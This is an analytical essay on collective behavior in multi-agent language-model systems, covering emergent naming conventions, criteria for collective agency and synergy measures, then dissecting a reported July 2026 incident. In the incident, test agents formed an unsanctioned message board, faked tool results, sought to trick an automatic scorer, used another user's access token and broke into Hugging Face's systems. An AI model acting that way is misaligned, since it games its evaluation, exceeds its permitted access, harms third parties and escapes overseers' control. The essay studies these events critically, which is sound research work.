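The result was different when the only options were Q and M. With empty memories, Llama 3.1 agents chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is not a significant preference, and the other three models showed no significant preference either. Yet in repeated runs, the populations favored one letter over the other. A tester who had measured only first choices would have predicted an even split.

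A very small first preference could have escaped the test, since 50.8% is also compatible with a true rate of 51.5%. But Flint Ashery and colleagues found a larger asymmetry by looking at how a single Llama 3.1 agent responds to its memories:

| What the agent remembers | Probability that it chooses M next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% |
| One interaction (average of the four possible memories) | 48.7% |
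| Two interactions (average of the eight most expected memories) | 56.3% |

After a match, the agent nearly always repeated its letter. After one mismatch, it nearly always switched to the letter its partner had used. After two mismatches, it no longer treated the two letters alike. An agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time.

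This small bias grows as agents interact. M appears more often in successful matches and agents repeat what has succeeded, so eventually the whole population uses M.

The same bias affects how easily a population switches from one letter to another. Flint Ashery and colleagues started populations in full agreement on one letter and added agents that always used the other. It took more of these agents to switch a population away from the favored letter than away from the disfavored one. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 populations that started on the disfavored letter switched without any such agents.

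### From one agent's memories to groups of any size

The follow-up study, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how an agent responds to every memory it could have. With two words to choose from, an interaction has four possible results, since the agent and its partner can each say either word. An agent that remembers up to five interactions can therefore have

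1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365

different memories. For each one, Flint and colleagues read off the probability that the model gave to each word. They stored the results in a table and used it in place of the model to simulate populations. The simulations agreed closely with runs in which the model made every choice.

They did this for four models and eleven word pairs sensitive to social bias. In some populations of 24 agents, interaction strengthened the preference that single agents showed with empty memories. In others it reversed that preference, or created one where single agents had none. First choices alone could not have predicted the results for "her" and "his", because all four models had nearly the same first preference, yet two models' populations settled on "her" and the other two models' populations settled on "his".

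The number of agents also mattered, because a few chance matches can decide the outcome in a small population but average out in a large one. As GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" grew, the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 100%. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was as small as two agents for one combination of model and words, and about 10,000 for another.

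### Irreducible or incompletely measured

Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, cite the Q and M result to support their view that analyzing individual agents in isolation can't fully explain collective behavior. They compare the question to a long debate in psychology about whether people's behavior comes mainly from their character or their situation, and argue that explaining the behavior of groups of agents requires a theory that combines the two.

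The result supports them if "in isolation" means giving an agent an empty memory and recording its first choice, because that measurement predicts an even split. But a tester can also give a single agent an invented memory of two failed matches and record its next choice. The preference for M then appears, even though the agent has never interacted with another.

The debate on methodological individualism involves a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the doctrine from atomism, the older idea that one can describe people fully before they have any contact and then work out what happens when they meet. Thomas Hobbes proposed imagining men as if they had sprung from the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no ties to one another. An agent with an empty memory is much like one of these men. Weber's individualism is less demanding because it allows people's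 thoughts and actions to depend on their dealings with others.

The results with Q and M therefore refute atomism for these agents but not individualism. The first measurement of single agents was incomplete, and a fuller one reproduced the groups' behavior. To show that a group's behavior is irreducible, someone would need to measure how each agent responds to every situation it meets, simulate the interactions correctly, and still fail to reproduce what the group does. Neither study of conventions reports such a case.

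A tendency in each agent is not enough to explain what a group does. Llama agents tested with empty memories preferred "straight" to "gay", and populations reversed that preference only when they had at least six members. The agents had the same policies in smaller groups, so no single score per agent can explain both outcomes. The explanation also has to include how many agents there are and who meets whom. Collusion can work the same way. A Q-learning seller's high prices disappear when it is paired with a new partner, whereas language-model agents carried their habit of accepting into new pairs. Even so, the price tables of two frozen Q-learning sellers together determine exactly what the pair will do.

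An empty-memory test can also mislead a tester who is looking for colluders, because agents in the code-checking task usually start accepting incomplete logs only after they have received some feedback.

For many agents, however, a complete measurement isn't practical. Agents that choose from ten words instead of two, and still remember five interactions, have about ten billion possible memories. Agents that exchange free text have far too many to list. With such agents, people can explain any failed prediction by saying that the individual measurement was incomplete, just as they can explain any collusion by citing a tendency to collude. Anyone who says the measurement was incomplete should name the missing property, measure it and use it to predict how new groups will behave.

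Baumann and Starnini suggest doing this in stages. A tester would start with a single response for all agents, then measure a separate one for each persona, and then let the response depend on the agent's history. The first stage at which predicted and simulated behavior agree gives the simplest description of the agents that predicts the group's behavior. If the predictions never improve, the case for a group-level explanation is stronger.

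A group-level explanation can be preferable even when an individual-level one exists. The philosophers Christian List and Kai Spiekermann argue that it is preferable when a group-level property can arise from many different arrangements of individuals and has the same effect in all of them. Their example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the hypothesis that democracies don't go to war with each other, which could hold for many different sets of citizens and institutions. In the largest populations that Flint and colleagues simulated, the same word won regardless of which agents met first. Someone who knows the model, the word pair and the population size can therefore predict the winner in those populations without following any individual agent.

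## Treating the group as a single agent

People often explain events by saying what a group wants, as in "the company wants a bigger market share". Claims about colluding agents can take the same form, as in "the pair wants to maximize its joint profit". Unless such a claim predicts what the members will do when something changes, it is no more informative than a list of what they did.

Suppose both sellers in the example market charge 1.925. A tester raises seller 1's unit cost from 1 to 1.2 and gives both sellers time to adapt. A single owner of both sellers would move customers toward the product that is now cheaper to make, while two competitors would both raise their prices:

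| What the sellers are like | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price |
|---|---|---|
| One owner maximizing joint profit | 1.925 → 2.07 | 1.925 → 1.87 |
| Two competitors | 1.473 → 1.61 | 1.473 → 1.53 |
| Two programs that always charge 1.925 | 1.925 → 1.925 | 1.925 → 1.925 |

Seller 2's price is the most informative because that seller's costs haven't changed. If the price falls to about 1.87, the pair is behaving like a single owner. If it stays at 1.925, the claim that the pair wants to maximize its joint profit described the old prices but failed to predict the new ones.

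### One agent in place of several

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a formal criterion for treating a group as a single agent. Under this criterion, a group is a collective agent when a model that treats its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts its behavior. Many philosophers also require the members to share intentions, but this criterion doesn't.

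One of the criterion's two tools is the causal game, a diagram of decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows from causes to effects. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) introduced causal games to combine game theory with causal models. Jørgensen and colleagues use a version that also includes the rule behind each part of the diagram, such as an agent's policy or the demand formula, so a tester can work out how one rule would change in response to another.

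The other tool, causal abstraction, is a relation between a detailed model and a simpler one. It needs two translations. The first, τ, turns a detailed outcome into a simple one, for example a thousand votes into one national decision. The second, ω, does the same for interventions. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

distribution of τ(detailed outcome) after y = distribution of the simple model's outcome after ω(y)

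For the simple model of the group to be valid, the tester must get the same answer by intervening on the members and summarizing the result as by summarizing the intervention and consulting the simple model. This must also hold when the tester doesn't intervene. The group is a collective agent with goal U if the simple model is valid and the group's policy in it always maximizes the expected value of U. Other standards of rationality can replace maximizing expected value.

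An actor-critic program, a common design in machine learning, meets the criterion. Its critic predicts the reward for each action and aims only to predict accurately. Its actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Together they act like a single agent that maximizes actual reward, though neither has that goal. Suppose action A yields an average reward of 0.3 and action B yields 0.6, so the actor picks B. If the tester changes the environment so that A yields 0.8, the critic revises its prediction and the actor switches to A, as a single reward-maximizing agent would.

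If the tester instead forces the critic to keep its old predictions, the actor stays with B and loses reward. The single-agent model contains no critic, so ω doesn't cover this intervention and the failure doesn't count against the model. Anyone who claims that a group acts as one agent should therefore say which interventions the claim covers.

### Countries that vote on pollution

In a larger example, Jørgensen and colleagues simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point and lose from the world's total, and each country votes on how much to pollute. The simple model replaces the citizens with five countries, each maximizing

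A × q − B × q² − D × Q²

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and A, B and D describe the country's preferences. Each country's best choice is then q = A/(2B) − (D/B) × Q.

For example, two countries with A = 8, B = 1 and D = 0.5 each pollute 2 units. A tax then makes pollution less attractive to the first country's citizens, lowering its A to 4. The model predicts that the first country will cut its pollution to 0.5 and the second will raise its own to 2.5, although nobody has intervened on the second country's citizens.

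In the simulation, the interventions changed individual citizens' preferences. A neural network learned from 1,000 of these interventions how to translate them into changes in the countries' preferences, and Jørgensen and colleagues tested the predictions on 500 others. The baseline always predicted the pollution levels from before the intervention. The errors below are averages, summed over the five countries:

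| Voting method | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves method, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the option with the greatest total benefit to its citizens. The country model is provably exact in this case. Under the random-dictator method, one randomly chosen citizen decides for each country. Each country still pursues a goal, but the goal changes with every draw, so the model can't predict what the country will do next.

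### Goals that fit anything

Any behavior is rational for some goal. If a group's goal assigns the same value to every outcome, every action maximizes it. A goal that assigns 1 to what the group did and 0 to anything else also fits perfectly. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behavior differs between at least two situations. This condition excludes a seller that never changes its price, but a tester can still invent a goal to fit each new result.

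The pollution example has some of this flexibility. If the two countries had polluted 0.5 and 1 after the tax instead of the predicted 0.5 and 2.5, values of 2.5 and 3.5 for A would have fit exactly. For any set of pollution levels, some set of country preferences fits. The result for median voting is informative because the network had to set the preferences without access to the test outcomes. But a similar network that predicted pollution directly, without treating countries as agents, might have done just as well. Jørgensen and colleagues don't report that comparison. A stricter test would make each country's preferences depend only on its own citizens, so the model would have to predict how the other countries would react.

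Having the same goal doesn't make two agents one agent either. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but a single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both, so the pair fails the criterion. The pair passes if each agent correctly assumes, when choosing, that the other will respond with its own best choice. Two copies of a language model with the same instructions could fail in the same way.

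Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a group is not a non-trivial agent if its members' policies never respond to changes in the other rules. Two frozen Q-learning sellers have such policies, since their price tables stay the same when costs change. To find out what such a pair is pursuing, a tester has to let it learn again after the change. The researchers didn't test any language models, but they suggest using results of this kind to check AI debate, a safeguard in which two models argue against each other. The safeguard fails if the models pursue a common aim.

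### A guessing game without messages

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests whether a group is more than a collection of agents without specifying a goal for the group. In the main experiment, ten GPT-4.1 agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, and they don't know how many others there are or what the others guessed. After each round, they all learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. To reach a target such as 153, some agents have to guess differently from others, because ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten.

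Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The theory-of-mind prompt included a persona and an instruction to consider what others might guess and adjust its own guess to complement theirs.

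The analysis uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Time-delayed mutual information is the mutual information between the present and the future, in this case between the guesses in one round and the group's behavior in the next.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, showed how to divide the information that two sources give about a target:

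total = redundant + unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together. The standard example of synergy is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two fair coins, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match:

| Coin 1 | Coin 2 | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
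| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Seeing one coin leaves both answers equally likely, so each coin alone gives 0 bits of information about the answer. Seeing both coins reveals the answer, which gives 1 bit, all of it synergistic. If both coins were copies of the answer, that bit would be redundant.

Riedl calculates the synergy between each pair of agents, using their current guesses as the sources and their next guesses as the target. A second score covers the whole group:

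(information that the group's error gives about its next error) − (the sum of what each agent's guess gives about that next error)

A positive score means the group's error predicts its own future better than the summed contributions of the individual guesses do. Because chance can also produce positive scores, Riedl compares them with scores from shuffled data. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round, which destroys any lasting roles. Another rearranges short blocks of rounds, which disrupts patterns over time.

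### Results by prompt

The whole-group score, corrected against shuffled data, was typically above zero with all three prompts. But only 3.5% of individual groups passed the test at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. The combined test of all 600 groups was still highly significant, so it must depend on a few extremely small probabilities or many moderately small ones. A few hundred shuffles are too few to measure extremely small probabilities accurately.

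The results for pairwise synergy depend on the analysis. The two lower rows divide guesses into three levels instead of two, and give the probability of so high a result if there were no real excess:

| Analysis of pairwise synergy | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that individually passed the test | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three levels, each agent's steady trend removed | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
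| Three levels, compared with simulated binary search | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Only the theory-of-mind groups fail when each agent's steady trend is removed, but they are also the only ones that pass when compared with simulated agents that search the range mechanically. Riedl considers the simulated comparison stricter and concludes that only these groups show coordination beyond independent reactions to the feedback. Strictness is a reasonable argument for preferring that comparison, but the conclusion then depends on a single result of 0.025 among many tests.

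The prompts differed most clearly in how well three agents' current guesses together predicted the next group error. With the theory-of-mind prompt, the guesses predicted it clearly better than in shuffled data, but with the other two prompts they did not. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so the prompt caused this difference. In the theory-of-mind groups, three agents gave almost no more information than the best pair among them, which suggests that the agents were aligned rather than combining in a more complex way. Agents in these groups also differed from each other more consistently in how high they guessed. The prompt told them to complement each other, so this is better evidence that they can follow such an instruction than that they would develop roles unprompted.

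Groups given this prompt did not solve the game significantly more often than the others. Across all groups, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better.

### Synergy without coordination

A high synergy score doesn't require the agents to coordinate. Suppose two agents ignore each other, and each repeats its own last choice, high or low, 90% of the time. Each agent's current choice gives 0.53 bits of information about the pair's next choices, and the two together give 1.06 bits. Williams and Beer define redundancy as the least information that either source (here, either agent's current choice) gives about each outcome, averaged over outcomes. By that measure, 0.53 bits are redundant, even though the agents' choices are independent, and the remaining 0.53 bits count as synergy. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues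 that this measure doesn't fully capture what redundancy means.

Shuffling the data wouldn't necessarily correct the error. Rearranging blocks of two rounds, as in Riedl's bias correction, keeps half of the round-to-round links and lowers the expected synergy to about 0.14 bits. Subtracting this leaves 0.39 bits of apparent synergy between agents that never interacted. Reshuffling agents into pairs from different groups would be a better control, because it keeps each agent's habits.

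The feedback can also raise the whole-group score, because it influences all the agents' next guesses. Suppose each of ten agents guesses high or low and goes against the last feedback 60% of the time. The group's state is the majority's guess, with ties settled at random. That state provides roughly 0.16 bits of information about the next state, and each of the ten guesses provides 0.014 bits, so the score is about 0.03. None of these agents has a role or considers what the others might do.

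Short records inflate the estimates as well. Riedl measures synergy over only the first ten rounds when relating it to success. Ten rounds contain nine transitions, but two agents with two possible choices each have 4 × 4 = 16 possible transitions. A standard approximation for the information that appears by chance alone is

(source combinations − 1) × (target combinations − 1) / (2 × transitions × ln 2)

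which here is 9/12.5, or about 0.7 bits. One agent alone would seem to give only about 0.24 bits, so much of the rest would count as synergy. Riedl reduces this bias by using few categories, smoothing the estimated probabilities and subtracting the scores of shuffled data. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, warn that errors accumulate because synergy is what remains after subtracting other estimates. They recommend checking the software on cases with known answers, such as XOR, and reporting results for more than one measure of redundancy.

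A more direct test would use held-out data. A tester could fit two predictors on half of the groups, one that adds up each agent's separate contribution and one that can also use combinations of agents. If the second predicts the remaining groups better, the combinations contain real information, because patterns that appeared by chance in the first half would make its predictions worse.

Collective agency can also occur without synergy, and vice versa. If two sellers always charge identical prices, either one's price reveals the other's, so their prices contain only redundant information. The synergy score is then zero, even if the pair responds to every change in costs exactly as a single owner would. The two agents that ignore each other have a high score but no common goal.

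Neither measure shows whether a group is doing harm. Agents that complement each other's guesses are doing the task they were given, but firms that take turns winning contracts also complement each other, at the buyer's expense. If a pair of sellers passes the cost test at the start of this section, the tester has learned that the pair pursues joint profit but still has to calculate what customers lose.

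## Applying the tests to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most accounts say the agents coordinated the attack. The agents left a long written record, and two detailed reports on it appeared on August 26. OpenAI wrote the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* after six days at OpenAI's offices.

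The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use one particular software flaw to obtain a hidden code, called the flag. Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. But they all installed software from the same internal store, and some found that they could leave notes there. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board between July 8 and July 13 and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues think the main motive was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that the agents could trick it.

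About 95% of the agents ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of their roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. The figure of 700 comes from this reading. The investigators warn that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about and may have made them look better coordinated than they were. Agents faked tool results in at least 96 transcripts, though every case the investigators found was a small test. OpenAI set the investigation's date range, agreed on its questions with the investigators, and could redact non-public information.

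### Harm and benefit

The incident has two possible third parties. Hugging Face is the obvious one, since the agents read private data and ran commands on its production systems. OpenAI is the other, because the agents undermined the test it had set them. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag without using the intended flaw.

Showing that the agents benefited is harder. The formal definition of collusion requires every colluder to gain compared with a baseline, and the natural payoff to measure is the ExploitGym score. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't submit calculated flags because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting them.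 The break-in came more than two days later and could hardly have improved on that score.

OpenAI writes that the collective "successfully completed its objectives". Wijk and colleagues report that the agents never found a general way past the scorer they imagined, at least by July 13. Many agents, including all the main organizers of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, probably before they could submit anything. The reports don't establish whether board users scored higher than they would have without the board. Comparing their final scores with those of agents that had the same tasks but no board would show whether they did.

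| Definition | Does the incident meet it? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and punishments | Not on the reported evidence | Agents pressed each other to help, but the pressure that Wijk and colleagues quote is an appeal to the common good, not a threat |
| Third-party harm | Harm yes, benefit unproven | Hugging Face lost private data, but the agents may have gained nothing from the attack |
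| Agreement | Yes in the everyday sense | Agents accepted assignments and asked each other for consent |
| Departure from an assigned role because of interaction | Partly | Many agents were already looking for ways to cheat when they found the board |

### The missing comparison group

If the board caused the attack, agents that never read it should have attacked Hugging Face much less often. The published evidence doesn't include those agents. OpenAI found most of the transcripts by searching for the board's name, so the main set contains only agents that had come across it. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 of the board's messages at random and traced all but one to agents in the set. This suggests that the set accounts for nearly all the board's messages, but the check can't detect an attacker that never used the board.

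The share of agents that joined the attack depends heavily on which agents one counts:

| Group | Number of agents | Share known to have joined |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | At least 20,000 (the lowest reading of "tens of thousands") | At most 3.5% |
| All board users | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Board users already active at least four hours before the attack began | 533 | Over 90% |

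The last row is the most useful for judging the board's effect, because these agents were there when the attack started. Among agents on the board, participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed a working method early on July 11. This before-and-after comparison needs a second group that was running in the same hours without access to the board.

Agents that never found the board would be a poor match for those that did, because the agents that found it may have been the ones most likely to break rules anyway. OpenAI reports that agents were more likely to use the board when they had more room to reason or difficult tasks.

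A little evidence suggests that agents can do some of this without contact with other agents. On May 13, in an unrelated training run, an agent looking for a missing file guessed that it came from Hugging Face and tried to find it there using another user's exposed access token. OpenAI attributes this to the agent's own reasoning. This was a much smaller step than breaking into production systems, but the agent apparently took it without encouragement.

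### What a shared model and task explain

OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Part of that training happened while an earlier, unintended message board existed, and OpenAI says the training sometimes reinforced the use of improvised channels. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the software store and erased the old messages. Agents in the new runs had started another board by the afternoon of July 8, and a separate agent, unaware of that board, started the main one about five hours later. Since no messages had survived, the idea of starting a board must have come from the model and its situation.

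The tasks gave the agents a common aim as well. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym has 898 tasks. No model has ever solved 198 of them, and many of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks are 22% of the test but made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. Two agents with impossible tasks have the same reason to cheat whether or not they communicate. They could also separately make the mistake of thinking the scorer would read their transcripts, because agents got that idea from the published paper on ExploitGym.

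The agents' mailboxes arose through both separate invention and copying. On July 9 an agent made a directory where others could leave messages for it, but none did. About five hours later a second agent did the same, and Wijk and colleagues think it had not seen the first mailbox. The next day, another agent looked inside an existing mailbox and wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the new convention. Counting all of these mailboxes as evidence of coordination would be a mistake, because only the last agent clearly learned from another.

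It is harder to explain by a common cause when the agents turned to Hugging Face. OpenAI launched them in batches over several days. If each agent had turned to Hugging Face after a certain amount of failure, those from the first batch would have done so days before those from the last. Instead, hundreds did so within hours of each other on July 11, after the working method appeared on the board. An outside event could have had the same effect, but it would have had to reach hundreds of separate sandboxes at once.

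### Did messages change what agents did?

At least one message clearly affected what an agent did. OpenAI reports that a GPT-5.6 Sol agent took a Hugging Face credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Sharing a model or a task with other agents can't explain how that agent got the credential.

Agents also acted on other agents' requests. One agent urged another to try something that might crash its container, the isolated computer it was working in. The second agent agreed, announced the test, and stopped running right afterward. Other agents then posted warnings on the board against repeating it. A single organizer sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced to it.

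Assignments don't seem to be the main reason agents joined the attack, though. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol tag the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several tags per agent:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment or division of labor | 25 |
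| Helping other agents | 21 |

Three quarters of these agents joined without a detected assignment, mostly hoping to find something useful for their own tasks. The table also shows that their motives are uncertain, since at least 86 agents must have had both of the first two tags. The conclusion that the scorer mattered most is based on a second classification of each agent's main motive, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for 30%. Wijk and colleagues say these two motives are often ambiguous, and they did not have time to check the tags carefully. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

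OpenAI lists "messages to peer models that caused those models to deviate from their goal" among the causes. The timing makes it likely that such messages were a cause of the attack itself, but this is an inference. One agent explained its decision to continue by writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it." It gave both reasons at once, so it is unclear from the sentence whether the impossible task alone would have led it to continue.

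### Sacrifices for the group

Some agents ran experiments for the board that could ruin their own attempt at the test. This is weak evidence of a single aim. One agent in control of every run would lose one to help hundreds, but a separate agent that cared only slightly about the group might do the same if it thought it had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets, and many volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One with a large budget left reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero".

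One agent was the first to propose an experiment in which a script would report on the scorer after an agent had submitted its answer. It removed its own script minutes before submitting because it decided the risk to its own task was too high. Agents that still expected to pass and gave that up for an experiment would be stronger evidence of a common aim. Someone could count them from the transcripts by sorting the agents that volunteered by remaining budget and by whether they thought they could still pass.

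### Agents that refused or objected

Agents often recognized that Hugging Face was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues describe one that read about the attack, judged it malicious and did not take part. Another continued the attack but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

The clearest objection came when an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It had doubts, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. The veto probably mattered, but the first agent was already hesitating and might have dropped the idea without it.

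These cases show that an agent could read the board and still decide against a plan, but not how often agents refused. Up to 53 of the 533 agents in the earlier table did not join the attack, but some may have been busy with other work or run out of budget. Calculating a refusal rate would require checking whether each of them had read about the attack and what it did next.

OpenAI later measured how often a model breaks into infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by more than 99% when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers' agents use. The agents' instructions and setup evidently matter a great deal. But the drop could have come from each agent becoming more cautious by itself, so the experiments don't show how much the board contributed.

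### What the press accounts claimed

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the board a "secret messaging board", while Wijk and colleagues call it "unsanctioned". The difference matters because "secret" suggests that the agents were hiding from people. One agent did call the board a "covert mailbox", but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to evade humans. The agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer and get past automated security checks. OpenAI staff had also noticed agents using earlier boards in May and June.

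In July, before the transcripts were analyzed in detail, Fortune (2026) published an article with the heading "The AI didn't know it was hacking". Later evidence contradicts this, because agents wrote that they had permission to attack only their assigned target. They may not have wanted to harm Hugging Face, but that doesn't mean they didn't know what they were doing.

The trade publication CyberScoop wrote of preventing agents from "independently orchestrating complex cyberattacks". "Independently" presumably means without human direction, but a reader could also take it to mean that each agent acted alone, which is the main alternative to the claim that they coordinated. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the charge that OpenAI failed to act on earlier signs, which could be true whether or not the agents coordinated.

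The investigators also asked a different question from the one in some coverage. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarizes METR's earlier proposals, including that an investigation should establish whether model instances "colluded". OpenAI and the investigators agreed to ask about "significant collaboration". The reports give strong evidence of collaboration, but agents can collaborate without gaining anything.

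### Logs and re-runs that would settle the rest

OpenAI could answer some of the open questions from its existing logs and others by running the agents again, with a simulated Hugging Face in place of the real one:

| Test | What the tester changes | Result that would count against the board as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Agents off the board | Nothing; the tester compares logs of agents with the same tasks, budgets and launch times | They tried to break into Hugging Face just as often |
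| Separate stores | Each agent gets its own software store, so no messages can pass | Attacks are just as common |
| Information without peers | Agents get the board's technical findings in a plain document that doesn't mention other agents | A change from the board would show that its messages mattered; no change would mean the information was enough |
| Edited history | A saved run resumes with one post removed | The agent does the same thing next |

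The first test is the easiest to run. If none of 300 comparable agents off the board had tried to attack Hugging Face, the true rate of attempts among such agents would probably be below 1%. But those agents also lacked the method and credentials that others had posted, so they might have been just as willing to attack without knowing how. The third test separates the effect of that information from the effect of other agents' presence by giving agents the information alone.

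All eleven agents that the investigators' software identified as the main organizers were gone by early on July 12, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. That could mean the attack depended on its organizers, but many ordinary participants had stopped as well. The remaining agents' transcripts would show whether each of them did less than before. Wijk and colleagues suggest that activity may also have declined because the attack had turned up little of use for tricking the scorer.

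Only OpenAI can repeat the experiment with the research model that did most of this. OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and they could not query it. Outside researchers could try the same tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model ran only about one in twenty of the agents involved and was trained differently.
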